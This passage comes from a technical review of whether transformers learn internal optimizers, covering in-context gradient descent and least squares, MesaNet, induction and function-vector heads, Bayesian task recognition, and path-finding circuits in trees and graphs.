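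Ahn and colleagues also found preconditioning in trained attention layers, but in their one-layer network, training fixed the preconditioning matrix in the weights. Here the network would compute a new matrix from each sequence.

### Evidence from simplified networks

Von Oswald and colleagues began with networks that had only linear attention and gave them tokens in which the pairs were already bound. A trained single layer reached the same error as one gradient step with the best step size and starting matrix, and its weights matched the pattern in Proposition 1. The researchers also found fainter structure in the weights, which they attribute to a modified objective found during training. For this network, as for the one-layer regression network, the weights and behaviour together identify the computation well. They provide no evidence about binding, because the researchers bound the pairs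 in advance.

The weights of a six-layer network fell into blocks, each close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so a single number could describe each block. Von Oswald and colleagues replaced the 3,200 parameters of each head with 16, and a network halfway between the original and the compressed version performed almost as well as the original. The network therefore runs a compact algorithm that treats all ten dimensions alike, but it is less clear which algorithm this is. The researchers found the compressed expression hard to interpret as mesa-optimization and could not connect it exactly to Proposition 2.

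They instead used one set of probes to try to read the next observation from each layer's activations, and another to try to read the preconditioned input. Both sets became more accurate in deeper layers and later in the sequence. From this they concluded that the transformer had learned a hybrid algorithm, in which each layer lowers the squared error and makes the remaining problem easier to solve.

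The first set of probes is weak evidence for this, since almost any network that builds up its prediction gradually would give the same result. The preconditioned input is more distinctive, and it was much harder to read from the networks trained with a single W. But other fast methods, including the Newton iteration that Fu and colleagues favour, also approximate this kind of inverse. Von Oswald and colleagues do not report changing the preconditioned input inside a network to see whether the prediction changed accordingly.

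They also compared the six-layer network with six steps of the algorithm in Proposition 2. The two had almost the same average error at every point in the sequence. They had tuned the algorithm's step sizes to minimize its error, not to make it resemble the network, so the match did not come from fitting one to the other. A match in average error is a loose test, though, because two methods with the same average error can make different errors on the same sequence.

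### Evidence from standard transformers

The next networks had softmax attention, feedforward layers and normalization, and received one plain observation per token, so they had to learn the binding step themselves. There is good evidence that they did. Some heads in the first layer attended to the current and previous positions regardless of the observations. A probe recovered the previous observation almost perfectly from the first layer's output, but did much worse with older ones. The attention pattern explains how the previous observation got there, which the probe alone could not show.

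In the partially observed task, each observation has five numbers and the hidden state has 15, so a network needs at least three consecutive observations to determine the state, even without noise. As the theory predicts, the first layer of networks trained on this task carried several past observations instead of one. In the nonlinear task, early feedforward layers developed features similar to those of the small network that had generated the data, and binding followed. Both results could easily have been different, so they support the theory.

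Binding alone does not point to least squares, because it is also the first half of an induction head, a two-layer mechanism that researchers had already identified in language models. The first layer copies information from the previous token. The second finds past tokens that resemble the current one and predicts whatever followed them, without fitting a model.

To tell the two apart, von Oswald and colleagues replaced one softmax attention layer at a time with a linear layer trained to reproduce its outputs. When the observations had enough dimensions, replacing any layer after the first made little difference to the error. The first layer behaved quite differently, as expected if it copies, since softmax lets a head concentrate on a single position. The later layers do not appear to be doing lookups, because an induction head's second layer also needs softmax to pick out the best matches.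 Lookup would also be a poor method here, since in simulations its error grew with the number of dimensions, while the error of least squares hardly changed.

This is good evidence against one rival explanation, at least for observations with many dimensions. It is weaker evidence for a least-squares solver, because nearly linear attention layers could carry out many other calculations.

As in the earlier comparison of error curves, the predictions of transformers with three and seven layers improved along the sequence almost exactly as those from three and seven steps of the algorithm in Proposition 2 did. Layers and steps cannot correspond one to one, however, because a seven-layer network that uses its first layer for binding has only six left for steps. On the two harder tasks, the algorithm matched the networks only when it was given the right features in advance, such as a suitable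 number of past observations joined together.

### Using the learned solver for regression

If the networks had learned a general way to fit linear models, they should be able to use it on a task they had never trained on. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this by giving them regression examples as a sequence of alternating inputs and labels (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …), without further training. The predictions improved with more examples but remained much less accurate than the best possible.

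Token binding explains this failure. The networks learned to pair every observation with the next one, which is right for their training sequences but wrong for separate input-output examples. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the query 3. The sequence is 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, and its consecutive pairs are (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 4) and (4, 3). Only the first and third are real examples. Least squares on all four gives a weight of 26/25 and a prediction of 3.12, when the correct answer is 6. Adding examples does not solve the problem, because each one adds another false pair.

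When von Oswald and colleagues applied least squares to the same mixture of real and false pairs, its error followed a similar curve. Both errors rose briefly before falling, a pattern that other researchers had observed in language models and called early ascent. This shared failure is better evidence about the algorithm than shared accuracy would be, because nothing in training rewarded it.

Placing a special token between examples and tuning only that token, with the network's weights fixed, reduced the error considerably. A tuned sequence of 20 tokens at the start further reduced the error on the first few examples. The networks could also learn a second regression problem after the first within the same sequence.

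### When training provably finds gradient descent

These experiments do not explain why training arrives at this solution. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) explained why in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, but only for a very simple case, a single layer of linear attention with the pairs already bound. Their sequences have no noise, and W is diagonal with entries of size 1, so each coordinate evolves separately and keeps its original size. They also assume that the relevant weight matrices start out diagonal and that training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps.

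The decisive condition is that any product of the first observation's coordinates and their powers must average to zero if at least one coordinate appears only once. For example, independent coordinates that are symmetric around zero satisfy this if the averages of their higher powers are finite. The condition keeps the off-diagonal weights at zero throughout training. Zheng and colleagues proved that the layer then converges to one gradient step from zero on the squared error of the consecutive pairs.

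They also proved that the learned method may predict badly. With long sequences, the layer multiplies the correct value of each coordinate by about cx², where x is that coordinate's starting value and c is the learned step size. The ideal step size is therefore 1/x², which varies between sequences, but the layer has to settle on one value for all of them. Training settles on

c = E[x⁴] / E[x⁶],

where E denotes an average over sequences. For normally distributed starting values with variance σ², this is 3σ⁴/15σ⁶ = 1/(5σ²), and the layer's predictions are on average a fifth of the correct values. Sequences with large values dominate the squared error, so the learned step suits them and is far too small for the rest. If each sequence instead starts with a single nonzero coordinate, always of the same size, one step size fits every sequence and the predictions become correct.

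Zheng and colleagues also considered sequences that always start with a list of ones, which violate the condition, and proved that training on them does not end at plain gradient descent. In simulations, the weights still had strong diagonals but also many nonzero entries elsewhere, which they interpret as a form of preconditioned gradient descent. When they kept the off-diagonal weights from changing, training again produced plain gradient descent. They also ran simulations starting from ordinary random weights, which the proof does not cover. The diagonal structure still appeared, but with different step sizes for different dimensions.

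The proof makes it more credible that training can produce gradient descent without anyone building it into the weights by hand. It does not cover binding, softmax or several layers, the parts of the 2023 account that most need support.

### The mesa-layer and MesaNet

Standard attention needs many layers to approximate the least-squares solution. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore designed a replacement, the mesa-layer, which calculates the solution directly. From the keys k and values v received so far, it finds the matrix Φ that minimizes

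½ Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + (1/2λ)‖Φ‖²

and applies this matrix to the query. With keys 1 and 2, values 2 and 4 and 1/λ = 1, the solution is (2×1 + 4×2)/(1² + 2² + 1) = 10/6. For the query 3 the layer returns 5, the number that the stack of linear layers was approaching. Without the penalty, the weight would be 2 and the prediction 6.

A two-layer network, with a softmax layer for binding and a mesa-layer for fitting, did better on the sequence tasks than every standard transformer, including those with seven layers. Deeper standard transformers came closer to its performance. Von Oswald and colleagues count these results as further evidence for their theory, but the results seem mainly to show that least squares suits these data, which was already clear from how they generated the data.

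They also tried the mesa-layer on English text. Small language models with mesa-layers predicted text better than those with linear attention. With two layers they essentially matched softmax models, and with four they came closer to softmax models than linear-attention models did. They acknowledge that these results are not enough to conclude that standard transformers perform mesa-optimization on text. In the abstract of a 2024 workshop version, however, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues hypothesized that transformers owe their strong performance to "an architectural bias towards mesa-optimization". The abstract of the revised paper does not include this hypothesis.

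The original mesa-layer had to process a sequence one step at a time, which made large models slow to train. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) introduced a version that can process many positions in parallel. It solves the least-squares problem with the conjugate gradient method, a standard iterative procedure for systems of linear equations, and can gradually discount older tokens. Their largest language model had a billion parameters and was trained on 50 billion tokens of text.

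The main comparison was between MesaNet and other recurrent networks, which keep a memory of fixed size instead of rereading all earlier tokens. Many of these also have a built-in learning rule. DeltaNet, for example, takes one gradient step on the squared error in predicting the latest value from its key. MesaNet predicted text better than the other purely recurrent models. It matched a transformer on average, doing better early in a text and worse later. On tasks that required recalling information from the input, it scored about 42% and the transformer 52%.

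MesaNet's solver normally ran for 30 iterations. When von Oswald and colleagues let it stop once its answer was accurate enough, it needed only about nine on average, and the model predicted equally well. MesaNet visibly optimizes each time it runs, and with this stopping rule it uses more iterations on harder problems.

Like TreeQN, however, MesaNet is an optimizer by design. Programmers wrote the solver and chose squared error as its criterion. Training determines the keys, values, penalties and rates of forgetting, and therefore which regression problem each head solves. The paper notes that training discovers the objectives "though not the optimizers themselves". MesaNet's results show that solving such problems inside a network is useful for predicting text, but they are not evidence that ordinary transformers learn to do it.

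### The four questions

In the networks that learned their solver, the candidates are successive estimates, such as those behind the predictions 3, 4.2 and 4.68. These estimates are not quite successive models of the sequence, because under Proposition 2 most layers refine the preconditioned input and only the final step combines it with the targets. Whether this counts as a search depends on how broadly one defines the word.

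The proposed internal criterion is the squared error over consecutive observations. In the single linear layer, the weights show that the gradient of this error determines the prediction. For standard transformers, the evidence comes from probes, error curves and the linear replacements, none of which involved altering the criterion to see whether the output changes.

Training produced both the pairing of observations and the fitting procedure, so the first half of the fourth question has a better answer here than in MesaNet. The regression test is also a modest example of a criterion that no longer fits the task. When inputs and labels alternated, the networks apparently kept fitting every consecutive pair, which had been the right way to predict the next observation in the training sequences but was wrong here. The result was only a poor prediction.

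## Whether pretrained language models learn from examples by gradient descent

Language models also learn in context, although their training data is ordinary text rather than regression problems or artificial sequences. A model will usually classify a film review better if the prompt includes a few other reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative". *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) claimed that gradient descent explains this ability too.

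Dai and colleagues compared learning from examples in a prompt with fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished language model further on examples of a task and so change its weights. They argue that examples in a prompt have much the same effect during a forward pass, without changing the weights. This claim goes well beyond the regression findings, because the forward pass would have to imitate the training of the transformer itself rather than fit a small linear model. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, point out that researchers use "gradient descent" for both ideas. Evidence that a transformer can fit a linear model is therefore not evidence that it imitates its own fine-tuning.

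### Attention as a weight update

The argument starts with a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W₀. Suppose gradient descent trains this layer on inputs xᵢ, and each input produces an error signal eᵢ, a vector showing how the output should change. The weights then change by ΔW = Σᵢ eᵢxᵢᵀ, and for a new input x the layer outputs

(W₀ + ΔW)x = W₀x + Σᵢ eᵢ(xᵢ · x).

The last sum is linear attention, with the error signals as values, the earlier inputs as keys and the new input as the query. Dai and colleagues apply this identity in reverse. They remove softmax from an attention head and separate what the head collects from the examples from what it collects from the rest of the prompt:

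output ≈ W₀q + Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ · q) = (W₀ + Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q.

Here q is the query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the keys and values of the example tokens, and W₀ stands for what the head does without examples. The examples act as if they had changed the head's weights. Dai and colleagues call the values "meta-gradients".

The worked regression example was one case of this identity, which holds for any values. The update is a gradient step only if the values are errors, as they are in that example. Dai and colleagues do not show that the values in a GPT model are errors.

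Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a more general result that does not require removing softmax. In a transformer block, attention passes its output to a feedforward network, whose first weight matrix is W. Suppose that attention outputs a without the examples and a + δ with them. Leaving out the residual connections, which complicate the formula, the examples have exactly the same effect as changing W by

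ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

If these are single numbers, with W = 2, a = 1 and δ = 2, the change is 4. The block computes 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 with the examples, and the changed weight gives (2 + 4) × 1 = 6 without them.

Dherin and colleagues also write the changes from successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that one can write any series of additive changes this way by choosing a suitable loss for each step. Their identity holds even for a network with random weights, and they stress that the hardware never computes the update. The algebra is therefore a way to describe in-context learning, but showing that a model learned to do gradient descent takes evidence from trained models.

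### The similarity scores

Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification datasets. They ran each model with no examples, with up to 32 examples in the prompt, and with no examples in the prompt after fine-tuning on those same examples. To make fine-tuning more comparable to learning from the prompt, they updated only the matrices that produce keys and values, and took one gradient step per example in the order the examples appeared in the prompt.

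Of the test items that fine-tuning corrected, prompting also corrected 86% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one. Prompting and fine-tuning also changed the attention layers' outputs in somewhat similar directions. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger, compared with about 0 for random changes. Dai and colleagues also found modest agreement between the two methods' attention weights.

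The overlap in corrected answers is weak evidence because prompting was so much more accurate than fine-tuning. On SST2, a set of sentences to classify as positive or negative, the smaller model scored 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with prompting. Prompting corrected 91.8% of the items that fine-tuning had corrected, which is no higher than its accuracy on the whole dataset. Any method as accurate as prompting would probably correct about as many of those items.

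Dai and colleagues also added an average of past values to attention, modelled on momentum, a technique that speeds up gradient descent by averaging past gradients. Average accuracy on six in-context learning datasets rose from 51.9% to 54.7%, which they count as support for their account. As they note, though, the change also makes attention favour recent tokens, which could help whether or not the values act as gradients.

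### Untrained models and layer causality

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a flaw in the score for attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled each output to length 1 before calculating its change, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose the original output is z, and prompting and fine-tuning add random vectors r and r′, at right angles to z and to each other, with squared lengths three times that of z. Both new outputs are twice as long as z, so scaling halves them relative to z, and the measured changes point along r − z and r′ − z. Because both contain −z, their cosine similarity is 1/4, higher than either average Dai and colleagues reported. Without the scaling, the average for the smaller model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

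Deutch and colleagues then calculated the scores for models with random weights. Such models cannot learn in context, so any similarity they show must come from something other than a learned algorithm. On the five datasets reported, the corrected score for attention outputs averaged about 0.09 for both the trained and the untrained model. On the other measure, the similarity of changes in attention weights, the trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15, and the trained model scored higher on three of the five datasets. Deutch and colleagues' conclusion that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones is therefore too strong for this measure. Some of the similarity may come from training, but much of it does not.

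A second objection is that information moves through the network in a different order during a forward pass than during fine-tuning. In a forward pass, layer 5 finishes before layer 6 begins, so examples can affect layer 5 only through the layers below it. Deutch and colleagues call this restriction layer causality. Fine-tuning compares the final output with the right answer and passes the error back through every layer, so the change to layer 5 depends on all the layers above it. A forward pass cannot simply carry out ordinary fine-tuning on itself, because those layers have not yet run when layer 5 does.

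They propose a modified procedure, layer-causal gradient descent, that respects this order. It converts each layer's attention output directly into a next-token prediction, using the conversion the model normally applies after its last layer. It then adjusts only that layer to improve the prediction and passes no error back to earlier layers.

This raised the average similarity to in-context learning from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention weights. The scores are still low, and both fell on one of the six datasets. The modified procedure also produced much larger gradients, which Deutch and colleagues could not rule out as the reason for the improvement. They describe the results as mixed, and note that the scores are based on the assumption that gradient descent happens in every layer, so the comparison could miss a mechanism confined to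 a few layers.

### Comparing prompting with actual fine-tuning

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared the models' outputs instead. They gave LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, up to eight examples from each of four classification datasets. They also fine-tuned the model on the same examples for 200 passes. In some runs they changed all the weights, and in others only the value matrix of one middle or deep layer, where the regression research suggested a small inner model might be.

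The comparison used three measures: accuracy, how many of their ten most probable next tokens two versions of the model shared, and how closely the probabilities of those tokens matched. Prompting and fine-tuning differed clearly on all three. Reordering the examples in a prompt changed the outputs less than switching from prompting to fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning on eight examples reached only 36% to 49% accuracy, depending on the dataset. With 512 examples it reached 65% to 75%, roughly what prompting achieved with far fewer.

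These results are evidence against the idea that prompting amounts to ordinary fine-tuning, but weaker evidence against gradient descent in general. Training 200 times on a handful of examples encourages overfitting, while a forward pass has room for only a few steps. When Shen and colleagues compared fine-tuned versions with one another, most pairs also shared few top tokens. Since two runs of gradient descent can disagree this much, prompting could differ from fine-tuning and still work by gradient descent. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not test every part of the network that might contain an inner model.

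Their theoretical argument is that the order of examples makes no difference to a gradient step on a batch, which adds up the examples' contributions. LLaMA's predictions did depend on the order, and varied more with it than those of models fine-tuned with two other common forms of gradient descent. Deutch and colleagues reply that Dai and colleagues had applied their updates one at a time, which makes order matter. The learned solvers for artificial sequences would also be sensitive to order, because each position can read only from earlier ones. The argument therefore rules out batch gradient descent, but not every form of gradient descent that a transformer might run.

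Shen and colleagues also object that the regression construction needs key and query matrices with over 99.99% of their entries equal to zero, whereas LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This objection seems weaker, because a network could run the same algorithm in rotated coordinates, and its matrices would have few zeros.

### Induction heads and function vectors

The main rival explanations involve particular attention heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) presented induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier matching token, as the main source of in-context learning. In small models, these heads appeared during training at about the time in-context learning improved, and removing them made in-context learning worse.

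Todd et al. and Hendel et al. later found that some attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, such as translating a word into another language. Todd et al. called it a function vector. Adding this vector to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without any examples in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they gave each model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of it, and measured how strongly each head, at each token in the copy, attended to the token that came after the same token in the original. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the labels in a prompt's examples, replaced one head's activation with its average from correctly labelled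 prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

Few heads were among the top 2% on both measures, and in seven models none were. But heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other, which had probably misled earlier researchers. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads without regard to this overlap, accuracy on tasks with ten examples fell more than when they ablated random heads. In models with over a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads lowered accuracy little more than ablating random heads did. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the strongest induction heads still caused a large drop.

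They also explain why the 2022 research reached a different conclusion. It measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In all but the smallest models, this measure depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads. Copying may therefore help a model use a long text, but may not be what lets it pick up a new task.

These experiments show which heads larger models need, but not how those heads turn examples into a function vector. Gradient descent could in principle produce such a vector, but the evidence for function vectors doesn't require it. A model may only need to recognize a task it learned in pretraining.

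### Recognizing a task by Bayesian inference

Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that in-context learning is a form of implicit Bayesian inference. A model learns many possible tasks in pretraining, then uses the examples in a prompt to infer which one is likely. If labels mostly help the model identify the task, wrong labels should do limited harm. *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that replacing correct labels with random ones often lowers performance only modestly on classification and multiple-choice tasks. A model that fitted the examples by gradient descent should learn the wrong labels.

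Recognition is a less natural explanation when the task has a continuous range of possible answers. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) gave 12 language models regression problems as plain text, with 50 examples each. On problems with three input variables, only one of which affected the answer, Claude 3 Opus had an average error of 0.14, compared with 0.12 for linear regression and 5.32 for random forests, a standard machine-learning method. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 also consistently outperformed predictions from the most similar examples. Copying a past answer could not achieve this, so these models seem able to fit a function to new numbers. But Vacareanu and colleagues did not look inside the models, and several algorithms could produce good predictions.

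Bayesian inference is also compatible with gradient descent, because it specifies what a good prediction is, and several algorithms could calculate that prediction. In the regression experiments, transformers' predictions matched those of ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty, but this did not show how the networks calculated them.

### When each mechanism appears

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers that could learn either to recognize a known process or to estimate a new one. Each training sequence came from one of K Markov chains, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present state. Each chain had ten states and its own transition probabilities.

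Suppose there are only two chains, equally common in training. State 1 leads to state 2 with probability 0.9 in chain A and 0.3 in chain B. If state 1 has appeared twice so far and led to state 2 both times, chain A is nine times as likely as chain B (0.81 against 0.09). A network that recognizes chains should then give state 2 a probability of 0.9×0.9 + 0.1×0.3 = 0.84 the next time state 1 appears. A network that relies only on frequencies in the sequence would give it a probability of 1.

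Gibson and colleagues found a separate circuit for each strategy. An induction head estimated transition frequencies by finding earlier occurrences of the current state and averaging over the states that followed. The other circuit, which they call a task-recognition head, encoded each pair of neighbouring states and averaged these codes over the whole sequence into a task vector. A feedforward layer then predicted the next state from this vector and the current state. When they replaced the task vector from one chain's sequence with one from another chain's, the network's predictions followed the other chain. Probes suggested that the vector represented the probability of each known chain rather than the transition frequencies, consistent with the Bayesian account.

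Which circuit a network used depended on the number of chains:

| Number of chains in training | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | To recognize the chains it knew |
| About 94 to 7,000 | To use an induction head first, then to recognize known chains after longer training |
| More than about 7,000 | To keep using the induction head |

The lower threshold depends on which circuit develops faster. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by telling the network which chain it was reading, the threshold rose about tenfold. The upper threshold, which they estimated by extrapolation, seems to depend on how many chains the network can store and retrieve.

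These numbers should not be applied to language models, because their training text does not divide neatly into a known number of tasks. More varied data also does not guarantee an induction head. A simplified network without one also learned to predict sequences from new chains when its task vector was large enough. Still, the order of events in the middle range resembles what Yin and Steinhardt saw in language models, where many function-vector heads began as induction heads during training and none changed the other way.

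The Markov chains also show how easily one could mistake an induction head for an optimizer. If each of the ten states is written as a one-hot vector, the least-squares matrix for predicting the next state contains the transition frequencies observed so far. An ideal induction head therefore makes the same predictions as a least-squares solver, even though it only finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages the states that followed them.

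### What would show gradient descent in a language model

To make a convincing case, researchers would have to identify what model the forward pass fits, which loss it lowers, and where in the activations the updates appear. The clearest sign would be an error signal. In repeated gradient descent on squared error, an example contributes less to the update as the current fit gets closer to its label, and nothing once the fit is exact. Induction heads, which copy, and task-recognition heads, which average, don't need to calculate this error.

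Researchers could look for activations that encode the current error on each example, alter them, and check whether the prediction changes by the amount the proposed gradient step implies. Regression prompts like those of Vacareanu and colleagues are a good place to start because the errors are known and a corrupted example can distinguish methods that otherwise make the same predictions. A model with random weights should fail the same test.

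### The four questions

Dai and colleagues did not read out a series of candidates, though their account would supply one if successive layers kept improving an implicit set of weights. The known chains are more obvious candidates, since the task-recognition head represents how likely each one is. But this looks more like classification than search. An image classifier also scores each of its labels, and Hubinger and colleagues do not count most classifiers as optimizers.

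Nobody has identified an internal loss in these language models. Dherin and colleagues write down a loss, but it doesn't qualify, because an optimizer's criterion has to guide its updates and they derive theirs from the updates after the fact. In the task-recognition head, the likelihood of each chain does guide the prediction, as replacing the task vectors shows.

Language models learn their in-context abilities in training, since their developers do not program them in. But no one has identified a criterion that the models optimize when they learn in context, so researchers cannot yet tell whether such a criterion could differ from the training loss.

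## Path-finding in transformers trained on trees, graphs and mazes

A route planner that compares paths by length is clearly an optimizer, so a transformer that learns to find paths is a natural place to look for a learned optimizer. Path-finding is also easier to study than in-context learning in language models, because the input contains the whole problem and researchers can work out in advance what each layer would have to compute to solve it.

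### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a transformer to find paths in trees. Each prompt listed a tree's edges, from parent to child, and then named a goal and the root. The transformer had to write out the path from the root to the goal. The trees had 16 nodes with at most two children each, and the goal was always a leaf (a node without children). The transformer had six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. The training set was a tiny fraction of the possible trees, so memorization can't explain this accuracy.

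In a smaller tree with root 1 and the edges 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 2→5, 3→7 and 5→6, the path to goal 6 is 1, 2, 5, 6. The first step is the hardest, because the edges leaving node 1 don't show whether 2 or 3 leads to the goal.

The network solves this by working backwards from the goal, a method Brinkmann and colleagues call backward chaining. The first layer copies each edge's parent into the position of its child, so the position that holds 6 now also holds 5. It also copies the goal into the last position of the prompt, where the network makes its prediction. In each later layer, the attention head attends to the edge that ends at the node most recently copied into the last position, and copies that edge's parent there too.

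| Layer | Edge the head finds | Node added at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 6 (the goal) |
| 2 | 5→6 | 5 |
| 3 | 2→5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1→2 | 1 |

The chain has now reached the current node, 1. The node before it in the chain was 2, so the network outputs 2 as the next step and repeats the process from there. Brinkmann and colleagues call these heads deduction heads. They are induction heads in reverse, since they copy what came before a match instead of what came after it.

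### Paths longer than the network is deep

The first layer pairs up the edges, which leaves five layers for climbing. A single chain can therefore cover at most five edges, but some paths were longer.

For these, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time, using positions whose tokens it no longer needs, such as commas, as working memory. Each of these "register tokens" starts its own chain from a node. Suppose the path runs through nodes 1 to 8 in order. After four layers, the main chain holds 8, 7, 6, 5. If a register token started at 5, it now holds 5, 4, 3, 2. The last two layers can join the chains where they overlap, which shows that 2 is the next step from 1.

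This only works if some register token starts from a useful node. The edge list comes before the goal in the prompt, so the network has to set the starting nodes without information about the goal. Each token's starting node depends mostly on the token's position. For example, one register token started from the node labelled 6 in most trees.

As a fallback, the network's last two attention heads lower the score of each edge's child and raise the score of its parent, except for edges that leave the current node. They also lower the scores of nodes already on the path. At node 2 in the small tree, the options are 4 and 5. The edge 5→6 raises the score of 5, while 4 gets no boost because it has no children. Node 5 therefore scores higher, which is sensible because a leaf that isn't the goal is a dead end. This guess is often right on long paths, since long paths in 16-node trees have few branches.

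### Testing the account

Brinkmann and colleagues tested backward chaining with causal scrubbing, a strict form of activation patching. This method uses a hypothesis about what a component represents to predict which activations can be swapped without hurting performance, then tests those swaps. In the small tree, the head in layer 3 should write 2, the node two edges above the goal. Replacing its output with its output on any other tree that has a 2 in the same place should therefore not hurt performance, even if the rest of that tree is different. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance under such swaps.

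On longer paths, the hypothesis still explained most of what the first four heads did. Swapping the outputs of the last two heads made the network give wrong answers with high confidence, which is consistent with those heads doing something else. In a separate test, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the register tokens' activations with those from other trees. This made no difference when the goal was up to four edges away, very little difference at five, and a large difference beyond that.

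This is much better evidence about an algorithm than researchers have for the least-squares solvers in standard transformers, which they studied with probes and error curves. But it covers a narrow case, because Brinkmann and colleagues trained the network on edge lists in random order and analysed it only on lists that ran from the leaves up to the root. For other orders, they report only preliminary signs of similar mechanisms.

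### Why climbing a tree is not search

Every node in a tree except the root has exactly one parent, so the network can find the path by starting at the goal and looking up each node's parent until it reaches the root. If it started at the root instead, it would have to choose between children at each fork, and a wrong choice might only show up several steps later.

The network therefore finds the path without searching in the strict sense. It does look ahead, because nodes several steps away determine its next output, but the main chain never holds two possible routes or scores one against another.

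Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, proved that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer to solve the same kind of task on new trees, provided that the transformer writes out its intermediate steps. It needs only one attention head to write the path from the goal up to the root, but two to write the path from the root down to the goal. In the second case, it first writes the upward path and then reverses it, which avoids having to choose a branch at each fork. One head finds the next node, and the other switches direction at the root.

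Two parts of Brinkmann and colleagues' network come closer to search. The register tokens produce several partial paths, and the network uses the ones that connect to the main chain, without scoring them against each other. The fallback scores the children of the current node, but its scores don't depend on the goal, so it is better described as a heuristic for avoiding dead ends.

### Graphs with real alternatives

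Adding an edge from a new node 8 to node 5 in the small tree gives node 5 two parents, only one of which leads back to the start. Climbing from the goal now involves choosing between them.

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained transformers on directed graphs without loops, in which nodes could have several parents as well as several children. Given a start and a goal, the network had to output the next node on a path between them. A problem's difficulty depended on its "lookahead", roughly the number of steps one must follow from the start to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

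In ordinary random graphs, the lookahead is nearly always one or two, and a network can do well by learning shortcuts. Saparov and colleagues therefore also built a balanced training set in which every lookahead was equally common, the wrong branches were at least as long as the lookahead, and extra nodes and edges made counting a node's connections useless. A six-layer network trained on these graphs was almost perfect on all the test sets. One trained on ordinary random graphs did badly on larger lookaheads, including some from its training data.

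To find the algorithm, they changed individual attention weights to see which affected the output, then altered parts of the input to see what information those weights depended on. They found that the network works on all nodes at once, storing at each node's position a set of nodes reachable from it. In each layer, a node copies the set stored at a node on the edge of its own set and merges the two. On the path 1→2→5→6, node 1 might first store 2, node 2 store 5, and node 5 store 6. Merging with node 2's set adds 5 to node 1's set, and then merging with node 5's set adds 6. Because a node can absorb a whole set at once, its reach can double with every layer, whereas a deduction head climbs one edge per layer.

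This procedure accounted for almost all the examples Saparov and colleagues analysed, and their method did not find it in an untrained network. The test is looser than causal scrubbing, because it requires an unbroken series of merges connecting the path to the output and discards attention operations that don't fit. They acknowledge that the network may also use other algorithms or heuristics. The merges were often smaller than they could have been, which would explain why a network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

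The reachable sets let the network choose between next steps. Nodes 2 and 3 can both follow node 1, but only one of their sets contains the goal. This is a simple but unusual kind of search. The network computes reachability for the whole graph instead of exploring promising routes first, and it checks only whether the goal is in a node's set. Any path to the goal counted as correct, so the task did not favor short paths.

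### Why networks fail to learn it

Larger graphs made this algorithm much harder to learn. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that had learned the task after 236 million examples fell towards zero. Bigger networks reached a mediocre solution sooner, but did not reliably find the right one more often.

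Saparov and colleagues predict that future transformers will not learn this task through standard training, though they say that much larger models or a different order of training examples might help. This prediction goes well beyond the evidence, because the networks in the graph-size experiment had activations of only 16 numbers and all the networks trained only on artificial graph problems.

Unsuitable training graphs may be part of the explanation. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied the simpler question of whether two nodes are connected. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can answer it exactly if no two connected nodes are more than 3ᴸ steps apart. Training on graphs within this limit favours the exact algorithm, while training on graphs beyond it favours a heuristic based on how many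 edges each node has. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs beyond the limit from training, standard transformers learned the exact algorithm too.

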